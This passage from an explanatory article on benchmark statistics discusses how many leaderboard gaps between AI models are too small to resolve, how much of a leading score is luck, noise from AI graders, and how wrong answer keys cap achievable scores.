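Kotawala also examined the ten leading models on MMLU-Pro. Four of the nine gaps between models adjacent in rank were unresolved, although the benchmark had 12,032 items. An unresolved gap can still be statistically significant, because the standard for resolution is stricter. One gap of 0.46 points was just significant by the usual statistical test, but the benchmark had only about half the items needed to detect such a gap reliably.

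Adjusting for the grouping of MMLU-Pro's questions into 14 subjects raised the number of unresolved gaps between models from four to six. One of the two added gaps was 6.6 points. Resolving it would take 432 items if they were independent, but 13,621 after the adjustment, because the lead came mostly from particular subjects. The larger number is appropriate for predicting which model would do better on new subjects, while 432 items are enough for comparing the models on the same 14 subjects in the same proportions.

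A small overall gain can also be the net result of large changes in both directions. In Cacioli's study, Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5, doing reliably better on 306 items and reliably worse on 254. If each of those 560 changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time. The evidence that Qwen 3 is better overall is therefore modest.

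The top score on a leaderboard is also partly due to luck, as is the best score from several prompts. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the luck by repeatedly drawing a smaller sample of tasks, ranking the models again and measuring how far the winner's score in each sample exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then scaled the excess down to match the full number of tasks.

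Two systems shared the lead on SWE-bench Verified with 79.2%, of which an estimated 0.9 points was luck. Seven of the 13 increases in the record during 2025 were smaller than that. The correction for luck was larger on short tests, reaching 3.9 points on a 50-task test of following instructions. Xu and colleagues checked the correction by ranking models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring them again on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the leader's average error from 2.4 points to 0.7.

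Xu and colleagues also grouped models whose likely ranks overlapped. Twelve of the 14 benchmarks had more than one model in the leading group. On SWE-bench Verified, that group contained 13 of the 173 models with 80% intervals for the ranks. A more cautious reader could use 99% intervals, which increase the group to 29 models.

AI graders add their own noise. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that on leaderboards of ten models, with each answer graded once, four to six of the nine gaps between adjacent models were too small to distinguish from noise.

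Small benchmarks can still separate models that differ enough. On *APEX-Accounting* (2026), which has about 160 tasks, 34 of the 36 gaps between nine models were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The other two gaps, of 1.2 and 1.9 points, were between models ranked next to each other. The benchmark scores individual criteria over three runs, which gives more information per task than a single pass or fail. A fixed rule such as "ignore gaps under five points" would discard some real differences, so it is better to calculate the resolution for each pair.

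### Wrong answer keys and the upper limit

Mistakes in the answer key limit scores from above, much as guessing limits them from below. If the key is wrong for a share w of the items, so that right answers to them are marked wrong, a perfect model scores 1 − w. A model with a true failure rate e on the other items has an observed failure rate of w + (1 − w)e. This equation has the same form as the one for guessing, so the LoQ formula also works for failures, with w in place of g.

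Suppose 5% of the answers in the key for the 198 items are wrong. A perfect model would then score 95% on average. To measure a model's true failure rate with a CV of 20%, its observed failure rate must be at least 18.9%, which means a score of at most 81.1%. With a perfect key, the limit was 88.8%. A score well above 95% would be suspicious, because the model would have to match some of the wrong answers, perhaps by having memorised them.

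Errors in the answer key can also make a ranking less certain. *SALUS* (2026) examined BIRD, a benchmark in which systems turn questions into database queries. After allowing for probable errors in the key, it couldn't separate the leading system from any of the next 20 with 95% confidence. This may overstate the uncertainty, because the ranking on a separate hidden test agreed with the original more often than the estimated noise would predict. But the hidden test might contain similar errors, which would also make the two rankings agree.

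Finding and correcting faulty items is better than adjusting for them. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) describes a statistical method that flags suspicious items for experts to review. On nine widely used benchmarks, up to 84% of the items it flagged were faulty.
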